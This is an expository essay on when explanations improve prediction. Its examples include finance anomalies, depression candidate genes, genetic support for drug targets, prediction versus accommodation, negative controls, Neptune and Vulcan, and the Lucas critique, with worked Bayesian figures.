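Here μ is the part that lasts and ε is luck or something temporary. Selecting patterns with a high r selects for both. A theory improves on mining if, among patterns with the same r, those chosen using the theory have a higher μ on average. Chen and colleagues call this "Cochrane's hope", after the economist John Cochrane, whose textbook advises researchers to look for the underlying economic sources of risk.

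A theory helps an investor only if the patterns it keeps hold up better than others with the same past returns. The number of patterns it excludes does not matter in itself, just as the number of candidates in a search does not.

The comparison doesn't show why the published predictors had so little advantage. They may have been better when the papers came out, then lost more of their return because investors read the papers and traded on them. Share returns are too noisy to settle this. A typical strategy's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 350 basis points, so its average over 60 months has a standard error of 350 ÷ √60, or about 45. Before rescaling, the average published predictor's return fell from 72 to 37 basis points a month. That drop of 35 is smaller than the standard error, so five years of returns can't reliably show whether a particular predictor has weakened.

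The papers also date from 1973 to 2016 and cover one kind of question in one field, so the result concerns theory as financial economists practised it then. Some of these economists may have started from a theory, while others probably found a pattern and explained it afterwards. The comparison does not separate the two. In the newest version of their conclusion, which the Japanese blogger himaginary (2026) quotes, Chen and colleagues add that they tested only strategies that use one predictor at a time. Theory might still help an investor to combine several.

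### Candidate genes for depression

A similar test in psychiatric genetics had a clearer result. Twin studies attribute roughly 37 per cent of the variation in people's risk of depression to their genes. When reading DNA was expensive, researchers could check only a few genes, so they chose *candidate genes* that seemed likely to matter. A favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that Prozac and similar antidepressants block. If blocking the protein relieves depression, inherited differences in how much of it people make might well affect their risk.

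By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes in this way, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014), but few groups agreed with each other. The review lists 26 genes for which researchers had pooled the results of several studies. Seven passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, when chance alone should have produced about one. But pooling published studies leaves out results that researchers did not report.

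Genome-wide association studies do not need a theory about any particular gene. Researchers test variants across the whole genome and usually accept only those with a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which is a 5 per cent threshold divided among a million tests. Finding anything at that threshold requires very large samples, which also made it possible to recheck the old candidate genes.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, each at least ten times. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, and they registered their analyses in advance. They defined depression in several ways, including by lifetime diagnosis, severity of current symptoms and repeated episodes. They also checked whether the genes mattered only for people who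 had suffered childhood abuse or poverty, as many earlier papers had proposed.

A study of 18 genes proposed to influence depression found no clear evidence for any of the proposed variants. As a group, the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain this. Earlier studies had often reported large effects from samples hundreds of times smaller.

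Genes do affect depression. Matthew Keller, the senior author, said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants influence it, each by a minuscule amount. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) makes the same point and notes that the candidate-gene hypotheses are often biologically plausible.

The early researchers may have been right that the serotonin transporter matters, but wrong that a common variant in its gene, SLC6A4, has a large effect. *An integrative mendelian randomisation and drug mechanism framework for target prioritisation* (2026) used inherited differences in gene activity as a natural experiment and linked higher SLC6A4 activity to a higher risk of depression, which fits with how antidepressants work. The early researchers' reasoning gave no estimate of the effect's size, and a study of a few hundred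 people could detect only a large effect.

### Drug targets with genetic support

Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the drug's *target*. Drug companies usually have a biological reason for choosing a target, but only about 10 per cent of the programmes that reach human trials end in approval. Inherited differences between people can be used to test that reason separately. If people born with a different version of the gene for the target have a higher or lower risk of the disease, a drug that changes the target is more likely to affect the disease too.

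Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how well genetic evidence predicts whether a drug programme will succeed. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes and compared them with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3 per cent of pairs. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from the first human trials to approval. For example, if 9 per cent of unsupported programmes succeed, about 23 per cent of supported ones do.

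Some details fit a causal explanation. Genetic support helped least in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, and most in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. The strongest evidence came from *Mendelian* diseases, in which a fault in a single gene causes the illness. Drugs with this support were 3.7 times as likely to succeed, although regulators and insurers also treat drugs for rare diseases differently. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had found a similar gap between Mendelian and genome-wide evidence.

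The size of a variant's effect on disease made no detectable difference. This makes sense if a variant changes a protein only slightly and a drug changes it a lot. So variants found in genome-wide studies can be useful for choosing drug targets, even though each one hardly changes a person's risk.

Genetic evidence also predicts side effects. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that drugs were twice as likely to have a given side effect if their target had a genetic link to a similar trait. A company's enthusiasm for a target would hardly produce these matching side effects, though it might help the drug reach approval.

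A later check confirmed the advantage but not its size. *ct-validation* (2026) repeats the original calculation with different sources of data:

| Genetic evidence | Trial records | Chance of approval, relative to unsupported pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original commercial database | 2.63 |
| Several open sources | Original commercial database | 2.65 |
| Original | One curated open source | 2.92 |
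| Original | Several open sources | 1.60 |
| Several open sources | Several open sources | 1.52 |

Changing the genetic evidence made little difference to the ratio, but changing the trial records moved it between about 1.5 and 2.9. Genetic support helps in every version, so the direction of the effect is well established, but quoting 2.6 as a fixed number is overconfident.

A more elaborate account of the genetics does not always improve prediction. A genome-wide study identifies a stretch of DNA, and researchers must then work out which nearby gene is responsible. Minikel and colleagues found that success rose with a score that estimates this from several kinds of biological data. But *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (2026), which covers 445 diseases, found that the score was no better at picking out future drug targets than choosing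 the nearest gene.

A genetic link to a disease does not by itself make a gene a promising drug target. In type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes behind inherited forms of the disease are targets of approved drugs. Of another 862 genes linked to the disease by genome-wide studies, only three had become approved targets without Mendelian evidence as well. Pain researchers have also had several high-profile disappointments with genetically supported targets, according to *Mapping the Extended Pain Pathway* (2026).

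Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had begun. This removes one source of bias, because companies could not have put extra effort into a target based on evidence they did not have. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that it also means nobody yet knows how much success rates rise when companies use genetics to choose their targets. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial it inspired, so a good answer will take time.

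### Plausibility and independent evidence

These cases may show that an explanation improves prediction if it has evidence apart from the pattern itself and rules something out, and that a plausible story picked from many possible ones does not help.

The candidate-gene studies suggest that a theory can rule out most possibilities without improving prediction. Researchers used biological reasoning to choose about 200 of the roughly 19,000 human genes that code for proteins, excluding 99 per cent of them, yet the most-studied genes were no more relevant than the rest. Plausible reasons to choose a gene were too easy to find. Serotonin, stress and the growth of nerve cells could each justify testing several genes, and a biologist could probably have made a case for many of the genes that nobody tested.

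Company accounts are almost the opposite case. The idea that accounts contain information about a company's value excludes very few ratios and leaves open whether a high ratio is good or bad. But much evidence supports it, and using it meant keeping half of the return instead of none. Genetic support for a drug target is specific and independent, since it excludes about 93 per cent of the pairs and comes from studies unrelated to the drug.

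Tuzel's property model is the hardest case for this reading. The model was specific and matched many facts about the American economy besides the pattern it explained, but the predictor still failed. One possible reason is that those facts showed only that the model economy resembled the real one, whereas the pattern depended on investors avoiding property-heavy companies because of the risk. Chen and colleagues cite surveys of finance professionals, millionaires and finance professors in which the risks emphasised in journals mattered little to people's real decisions.

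That answer is reasonable, but it comes after the fact, and someone could defend the interpretation against any failure in the same way. To use it in forecasting, a researcher would have to say in advance which link in the mechanism the pattern depends on and what evidence supports that link. Genetic studies of drug targets come close to this, because they test whether changing the target changes the disease.

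The two fields also differ because investors can eliminate a pattern by trading on it once they know about it, whereas publishing a genetic pattern doesn't change anyone's genes. A correct theory of investors' mistakes could therefore look useless in the finance comparison, while an equally good theory of a disease would keep its advantage.

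## Testing an explanation by its further predictions

The shopkeeper already knew that her takings rose with the river when she adopted the boat story. The story about rain and walkers explains the same records equally well, and she could probably think of a third. Philosophers say that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. On this definition, a hypothesis can predict data that people already had, as long as they did not use those data to design it.

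Most people feel that a result supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory was adjusted to fit it (accommodation). Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to fit the result, publicly predicts that result and then runs the experiment again. This seems seriously deceptive, which suggests that accommodation gives a theory less support. It is harder to explain why, since the theory and the data are the same either way.

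### Does it matter which came first?

In the 1840s the English scholar William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising must be true, because luck could not explain its success. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not make much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the present. Whewell went too far, because false theories also make successful predictions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries.

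In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before they see the data usually have some other reason to believe it, which adds to the support from the data. Keynes thought that a hypothesis that was only a guess gains nothing from having come first. In Bayesian terms, hypotheses proposed in advance tend to have higher priors, but the timing doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

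In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher described a case that seems to count against Keynes. A man watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds "heads" for the hundredth. A woman writes down her predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one. She gets the first 99 right, and she too has written "heads" for the last. The two lists are identical, but almost anyone would rather bet on hers, even though we know of no reason she should have been able to foresee the tosses.

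Maher's explanation is that her success shows she has a reliable method. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 630 billion billion billion. Even if we had thought that only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses, we should now be almost certain that she is one of them. The man's list would have matched the 99 tosses whatever his method was, so we learn nothing from the match about how good he is at forecasting. Keynes could probably have accepted this. The woman's successes are evidence that she had good grounds for her list, though nobody else knew what they were.

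Another philosopher, Marc Lange, imagined a version in which the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, and both people predict that the alternation will continue. We would then trust them about equally, because the sequence suggests that something is producing it. In Maher's version we see no such connection between the tosses, and only the woman's success makes us think there is one.

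John Worrall has applied a similar idea to scientific theories. Researchers often use data to set an adjustable number in a theory. The data then support the theory with that number only if there is already reason to accept the underlying theory. If boats are the cause, the shopkeeper's records support the claim that each foot of water brings boat crews who spend $190. But the records give her no reason to think that the cause is boats rather than rain.

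By the same reasoning, very old data can support a new theory. People have known since antiquity that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. In Copernicus's system this happens automatically, because the Earth also moves and periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to give the planets extra circular motions and adjust them to fit. Worrall therefore counts the backward motion as support for Copernicus's theory, even though Copernicus already knew about it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that even Maher's account gives the order of events no scientific importance of its own.

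Some accommodation is entirely sound. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who works out a class's average test score by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of students. The resulting hypothesis about the average was bound to fit the scores, whatever they were. But it would not have fitted them if it had been false, so the scores are excellent evidence for it.

#### Overfitting and fraud

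Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny forms a theory from the first part of a data set and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie forms hers after seeing all the data. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. If we can examine both theories and score them for fit and complexity, perhaps with the Akaike criterion, it no longer matters that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not.

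One critic has replied that this argument depends on an unsupported comparison of probabilities and has implications that favour accommodation. Accommodation could have an advantage because Annie fitted her theory to more data than Penny did, and a larger data set leaves less room for overfitting. If both were equally careful, Annie's theory should forecast slightly better.

Another possible advantage of accommodation is that it gives scientists less reason to tamper with their data. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that a scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to invent or discard data until the rest agree with it, while one who has no hypothesis yet can choose one that fits whatever turns up. Gregor Mendel's data on peas agreed so closely with his theory that the statistician Ronald Fisher suspected someone had altered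 them. In one experiment the theory implied a ratio of 3 to 1 and Mendel reported 3.01 to 1. Dellsén cites surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had.

Being less sure of the data probably has only a small effect on the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has a 60 per cent chance of being true if the data are genuine and a 20 per cent chance if they are not. If we are 98 per cent sure of the data when the hypothesis accommodates them and 93 per cent sure when it predicts them, its probability is 59 per cent in the first case and 57 per cent in the second. The difference disappears if someone with no stake in the prediction collects the data. Accommodated data can be faked too, since a dishonest researcher could invent a striking pattern and then explain it. Dellsén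 does not deny that prediction has advantages, and thinks that in most cases there is no obvious way to tell whether they outweigh those of accommodation.

Prediction still has some special value, though less than Whewell thought. If we can't see how people arrived at a hypothesis, a successful prediction suggests that they had good grounds for it, or at least did not adjust it to fit the data. This is also why it is a worry when researchers present after-the-fact hypotheses as predictions. But if we know how someone built the hypothesis, we can judge the method directly. The shopkeeper knows how she came up with the boat story and that the river records could not have counted against it, so she needs an observation that could.

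### What else the boats imply

An *auxiliary prediction* is an observable consequence of an explanation beyond the pattern it was proposed to explain. The shopkeeper already has one for winter, when the boats are in their yards. The link between the river and the takings should disappear then if boats are responsible, and continue if rain is.

Suppose she starts with even odds between boats and rain. A winter's records are noisy, so neither explanation makes the outcome certain. She thinks the link will seem to vanish with a probability of 0.9 if the boats are responsible. If rain is responsible, she still gives this a probability of 0.3, since a real link might be hard to see in so few weeks.

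- If the link vanishes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, so the odds on the boats are multiplied by 3. Their probability rises from 50 to 75 per cent.
- If the link continues, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, so the odds are divided by 7. Their probability falls to 12.5 per cent.

The test is worth making because the rain explanation predicts a different result. By contrast, both explanations predict that she will sell more bread in weeks when the river is high. If both give that a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from her bread sales. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the rival explanation makes it very unlikely. If the probability under rain were 0.05 instead of 0.3, a success would multiply the odds by 18. Whewell was right to emphasise surprising predictions, provided that "surprising" means unlikely if the hypothesis is false.

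The winter test also depends on an *auxiliary assumption*, a background claim that she needs in order to get a testable prediction out of the story. Here it is that the boats really do stay in their yards. Suppose she is only 80 per cent sure of this. If it is false, boats will keep passing the shop all winter, the link will continue, and it will seem to vanish only by bad luck, with a probability of 0.3. The probability that the link vanishes, given the boat story, is now

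0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

A success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.78 ÷ 0.3, or 2.6. A failure has probability 0.22 under the boat story and 0.7 under rain, so it divides the odds by only about 3.

| How sure she is of the assumption | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.75 |

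Doubt about the assumption weakens the evidence from a failed prediction much more than the evidence from a successful one. If the link vanishes as predicted, the assumption was probably fine, but if it continues, she can blame the assumption rather than her explanation. Phoning the boatyard before winter to check the assumption would make a failure about twice as informative, but would hardly change what she could learn from a success.

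All of these figures compare boats with rain as explanations. A cause that the shopkeeper has not thought of might also produce a link that vanishes in winter, and then the successful prediction would not favour the boats over that cause. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) argues that critics of a causal claim should therefore propose plausible, testable alternatives rather than express general disbelief. If a friend suggests that summer visitors cause the pattern, the shopkeeper can distinguish visitors from boat crews by checking, for example, whether the extra sales are of postcards or bottled gas.

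### Making theories elaborate

The statistician William Cochran recalled a meeting at which someone asked Fisher how observational studies could get from association to causation. Fisher answered, "Make your theories elaborate." This puzzled Cochran, because the usual advice is to keep theories as simple as the data allow. Fisher meant that researchers should work out as many different consequences of a causal hypothesis as they can, then plan studies to check each one.

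*Implication Analysis*, a proposal for research in the social sciences, builds on Fisher's remark and on the studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. If smoking causes the disease, heavier smokers should get it more often, people who quit should be at lower risk than those who continue, and rates among women should have risen later than among men, because women took up smoking later. All three predictions turned out to be true.

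Fisher doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. He suggested that some people might have genes that inclined them both to smoke and to develop the disease. That could explain why smokers got more lung cancer and, with further assumptions, why heavy smokers got the most. It could not easily explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades, since a population's genes do not change that fast.

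Testing several predictions helps because a rival explanation has to match all of them. *Multivariate one-sided testing in matched observational studies as an adversarial game* (2018) makes this point about hidden bias, an unmeasured difference between the groups a researcher compares. A single association is easy to attribute to hidden bias, but only a particular kind of hidden bias could reproduce a complex pattern that the researcher had predicted.

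The paper also notes a difficulty, which is that testing many outcomes normally means applying stricter thresholds to each. Whether the extra tests help or hurt depends on what the researcher has committed to. Say an explanation gives each of three independent predictions a probability of 0.9, and its rival gives each 0.3:

| Result | Probability under the explanation | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio |
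|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 73% | 2.7% | 27 |
| At least one succeeds | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 |

If all three predictions succeed, a researcher who reports every result can multiply the odds by 27. But a reader who hears only that "a prediction of the theory came true" learns almost nothing without knowing how many others failed.

So researchers should fix the list before they look at the results. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) recommends writing down the outcomes and methods of analysis in advance. Researchers who need to explore the data first can hold back part of the sample for the test. They will still think of further questions later. In a study of mountaintop mining, for example, researchers found a significant effect only in the last of three planned periods, then looked for the year it began. The paper recommends publishing such analyses but labelling them as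 exploratory.

The predictions are also more valuable if they concern different places or kinds of data, as when the economist Michael Kremer tested a theory of population growth on landmasses that had long been cut off from one another. Predictions that share an auxiliary assumption can all fail together if that assumption is false. If the shopkeeper tested two winters and the link continued in both, the two failed predictions would divide the odds on the boat explanation by about 10, provided each test relied on a separate assumption that was 80 per cent likely to be true. If both tests relied on the same assumption about the boatyard, the failures would divide the odds by less than 5.

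### Effects that should be absent

Some of the most useful predictions are that an effect will be absent. Epidemiologists often compare people who took a treatment with people who did not, but the two groups may differ in other ways. One check, called a *negative control*, is to look for a benefit where the treatment could not have caused one. If a benefit appears there too, something else must be producing it. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that political scientists and economists use a closely related check, the placebo test.

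Many studies found that older people vaccinated against influenza were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who were not. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and made the same comparison before, during and after each season. If the vaccine explained the difference in deaths, there should have been little difference before the season, when the vaccine could not have prevented many deaths because influenza had not yet arrived.

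| Risk for vaccinated people, relative to unvaccinated people | Before the season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

In the months before the flu season, vaccinated people were 61 per cent less likely to die. During the season, when the vaccine could work, they were only 44 per cent less likely to die. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit. They tried to correct for it using diagnoses in people's medical records, but the correction made the apparent benefit larger in all three periods.

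The bias seems to fade with time, perhaps because the people too ill to be vaccinated in the autumn were the first to die. If it faded steadily, the relative risk of death during the season would be about 0.57, halfway between 0.39 and 0.74, even if the vaccine did nothing. The observed figure was 0.56, so bias could explain nearly all of the apparent benefit. But this is a weak test of the vaccine itself, because influenza causes only a small share of deaths even in winter. A vaccine could prevent many of those deaths and hardly change the total.

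Researchers can also use a negative control to check whether they have removed a bias. In a 2008 follow-up study in *The Lancet*, largely the same team found that vaccinated people had a 40 per cent lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season, when the vaccine could not have been protecting them. MDedge reported that this difference essentially disappeared after the team adjusted for how frail and ill people were. That gave the team some reason to trust the same adjustment during the season, when it left a difference in pneumonia risk too small to distinguish from zero.

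*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a negative control. The treatment must have no effect on the control outcome, and the control outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Deaths before the flu season clearly meet the first condition but meet the second only roughly, because the bias was changing from month to month.

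Researchers cannot test the second condition directly, and few argue for it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3 per cent explained why the control should share the biases of the main comparison. A control can show no effect because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel. It can also show an effect that has nothing to do with the main result. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that such an effect may come from errors in measuring the control, for example. The vaccine study is unusually convincing because the false benefit was larger than the benefit it called into question.

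### When a prediction fails

Suppose the river still tracks the takings in winter. That counts against the boat story but doesn't refute it, because a few owners may have kept their boats on the water, or the gauge may have frozen and given false readings. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false.

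Probabilities allow us to say more than that. In the winter test, a failure is evidence against both the boat story and the assumption that the boats stay in their yards. How the blame divides depends on how confident the shopkeeper was in each:

| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Boat story, if she gave it even odds | 50% | 24% |
| Boatyard assumption | 80% | 70% |
| Boat story, if she was nearly certain of it | 95% | 86% |
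| Boatyard assumption | 80% | 43% |

She should mostly blame the story in the first case and the assumption in the second, where she should also check whether there are boats on the river. A scientist who defends a well-supported theory against an awkward result may therefore be reasoning well. But a believer who started out far too confident would use the same calculation, so the assumption needs a separate check.

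In 1919, astronomers tested a prediction of Einstein's general theory of relativity. According to the theory, starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Two British expeditions photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Each produced a result that supported Einstein, but the expedition to Brazil also produced a second result that seemed to refute him. The astronomers discarded it because they concluded that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror.

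A sceptic might suspect them of discarding the answer they did not like. Mayo argues that the decision was legitimate because they had good evidence about the mirror. Robert Hudson, another philosopher, thinks the historical evidence gives some reason to doubt that. Both rightly focus on whether anyone could tell that the mirror was faulty without checking its result against Einstein's prediction.

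### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers faced a larger version of the problem in the early nineteenth century, when Uranus began to stray from the path they had calculated for it. Newton's law of gravity might fail that far from the Sun, or the calculation might have been wrong to assume that astronomers knew about every body large enough to disturb the planet.

John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France both blamed that assumption. Each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. Le Verrier sent his prediction to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle began looking on the night of 23 September 1846. He found Neptune that same night, within one degree of the predicted place. A random guess along the planets' path through the sky would come that close about once in 180 tries. A few weeks later, William Lassell discovered a moon of Neptune,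 and astronomers could use the moon's orbit to work out Neptune's mass without relying on Uranus.

The success supported only some of the assumptions behind the calculation. Adams and Le Verrier had both used the Titius–Bode rule as a guide to the planet's distance, and both put it much too far from the Sun. They also made it too massive, which partly offset the error, so the direction came out right. A successful prediction supports the assumptions it needed. This one needed an unseen planet and Newton's law, but a range of distances would have led Galle to search much the same part of the sky.

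In 1859 Le Verrier found a similar discrepancy in the motion of Mercury. The point where it comes closest to the Sun was moving round by about 38 arcseconds a century more than he could explain (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury. That year a French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier was convinced and calculated an orbit from the report. The proposed planet became known as Vulcan.

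The case for Vulcan was arguably stronger at that point than the case for Neptune had been in 1845, because Le Verrier had already used the same argument and been right. If Vulcan existed, it should sometimes cross the face of the Sun and be visible during total eclipses. Observers watched for a crossing that Le Verrier had predicted for March 1877 and saw nothing. Two astronomers reported sightings during an eclipse in 1878, but others could not confirm them, and photographs of later eclipses showed no planet.

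A small planet so near the Sun would be easy to miss, so one failed search could not rule it out. If each search had an even chance of finding Vulcan if it existed, one failure would halve the odds of its existence, and ten independent failures would divide them by about a thousand. A supporter could reply that the searches were not independent, because all ten would have failed if the matter near the Sun consisted of bodies too small for any telescope to detect. But that reply would save the idea only by dropping the prediction of a visible planet, which had made it easy to test.

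Others blamed Newton's law instead. The American astronomer Asaph Hall showed in 1894 that Mercury's motion could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than exactly 2. Hall had chosen the number to fit Mercury's motion, so the fit was not evidence for it. But the same exponent would also slightly alter the Moon's orbit, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of that orbit had ruled it out.

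In 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity that Mercury's orbit should shift by an extra 43 arcseconds a century. The theory had no number he could have adjusted to get this result. Astronomers had known about the extra shift for more than fifty years, but most philosophers who discuss the case still count it as a prediction, because Einstein does not seem to have used it to build the theory.

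### Ad hoc rescues

Neptune and Vulcan show that we can't reject a hypothesis just because somebody invented it to save a theory. The philosopher Karl Popper objected more narrowly to hypotheses that people introduce to explain a particular difficulty and cannot test independently, which he called *ad hoc*. In a standard example, eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston, but some substances gained weight when they burned. Some defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. This explained the weight gain, but it gave chemists nothing new to look for and conflicted with what they knew about matter.

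Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, judged a whole series of changes to a theory. In his account, scientists protect a *hard core* of central claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. This is legitimate as long as each adjustment predicts a new, unexpected fact, which makes the research programme *theoretically progressive*. It is also *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions come true. Elie Zahar later distinguished three complaints that people conflate when they call an adjustment "ad hoc". The adjustment may predict nothing new, its new predictions may lack confirmation, or it may not fit the spirit of the theory it is meant to save.

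| Rescue | What else it implied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A planet beyond Uranus | A new planet at a stated place in the sky | Galle found it in 1846 |
| A planet inside Mercury's orbit | Crossings of the Sun and sightings at eclipses | Astronomers never confirmed one |
| Gravity with an exponent of 2.00000016 | A slightly different orbit for the Moon | Brown ruled it out by 1903 |
| Phlogiston with negative weight | Nothing new that chemists could check | No test |
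| The neutrino | A particle that passes through almost all matter | Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956 |

The Vulcan hypothesis passes Popper's test, since astronomers could look for the planet and did. In Lakatos's terms, the hypothesis was theoretically but not empirically progressive. That verdict seems right, because the idea was reasonable but turned out to be false.

The neutrino is a harder case. Wolfgang Pauli proposed it in 1930 because energy seemed to go missing when some atomic nuclei decayed, and he worried that nobody could ever detect it. Popper's criterion, read strictly, would have ruled it out, yet experimenters found it 26 years later. What people can test depends on their instruments, so a rescue that looks ad hoc today may become testable later. Lakatos avoids rejecting such ideas too early by judging a programme over the long run, but he sets no time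 limit, so supporters of a failing theory can always say that confirmation will come later.

Someone who has to make forecasts in the meantime can work out roughly how much each excuse weakens an explanation. Suppose the boat story has failed in three weeks, and the shopkeeper blames a festival for the first, a closed lock for the second and a fuel shortage for the third. If each excuse had a 20 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true is 0.8 per cent. The odds of the boat story against a rival that led her to expect bad weeks therefore fall by a factor of 125. She can reverse most of that fall by checking the excuses. If the festival's organisers tell her that the crews moored there, and she finds the lock's closure in the lock-keeper's log, those two weeks no longer count against the boat story. The fuel shortage, still unchecked, lowers the odds by a factor of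 five.

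## Why reliable patterns stop

Even if the boat story is true and passes its winter test, the shopkeeper's forecasts could become permanently wrong once the marina opens. A real pattern can stop because people react to it, because a link in its mechanism changes, or because something that was growing reaches a limit.

### Using a pattern to set policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that since 1861 British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. By the 1960s many economists thought a government could keep unemployment permanently lower if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained how such a relation could fit the data for years and still fail when a government relied on it.

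His example uses output, which usually rises when unemployment falls. He imagines many separate markets, where each seller sees her own price but not the general level of prices. If her price rises more than she expected, customers may want more of her goods, in which case she should produce more. But if all prices are rising, she gains nothing by producing more. She has to guess how much of the unexpected rise comes from each cause.

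Her best guess depends on experience. Say prices in single markets vary around the general level with variance τ², and the general level varies around what people expected with variance σ². She should then attribute to her own market a share of the surprise equal to

θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If she raises output by β per cent for each 1 per cent rise in her price relative to others, averaging over all sellers gives

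output above normal = βθ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose τ is 2 percentage points, σ is 1 and β is 0.5. Then θ is 0.8 and βθ is 0.4. While people expect 2 per cent inflation, an economist who plots output against inflation will find the line

output above normal = −0.8 + 0.4 × inflation

The line seems to promise that 6 per cent inflation will keep output 1.6 per cent above normal for ever. But the −0.8 is really −0.4 times the 2 per cent that people expected. Once they expect 6 per cent, it becomes −2.4, and output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, sellers learn that most surprises are general ones, and the slope falls too:

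| Expected inflation | σ | θ | Line the economist would fit | Output at 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 + 0.4 × inflation | 1.6% above normal |
| 6% | 1 | 0.8 | −2.4 + 0.4 × inflation | normal |
| 6% | 4 | 0.2 | −0.6 + 0.1 × inflation | normal |

This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. Lucas thought it seldom mattered for short-term forecasts, because expectations usually change slowly and forecasters kept refitting their equations to recent data. He objected to using the same equations to compare policies, because a good forecasting record under one policy is no evidence that the equations will hold under another. For example, economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that companies expected it to be permanent. Lucas calculated that if the credit was usually off for five years and then on for one, switching it on could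 have about 4.5 times the estimated effect, because companies would hurry to use it.

The historical evidence partly supports Lucas. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data. They found that the coefficients linking wages to unemployment and prices shifted when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the period after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sharply changed its policy to bring inflation down. He found little direct effect on the Phillips curve up to 1982, though the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. A change of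 policy may alter expectations in bond markets long before it alters them in wage negotiations.

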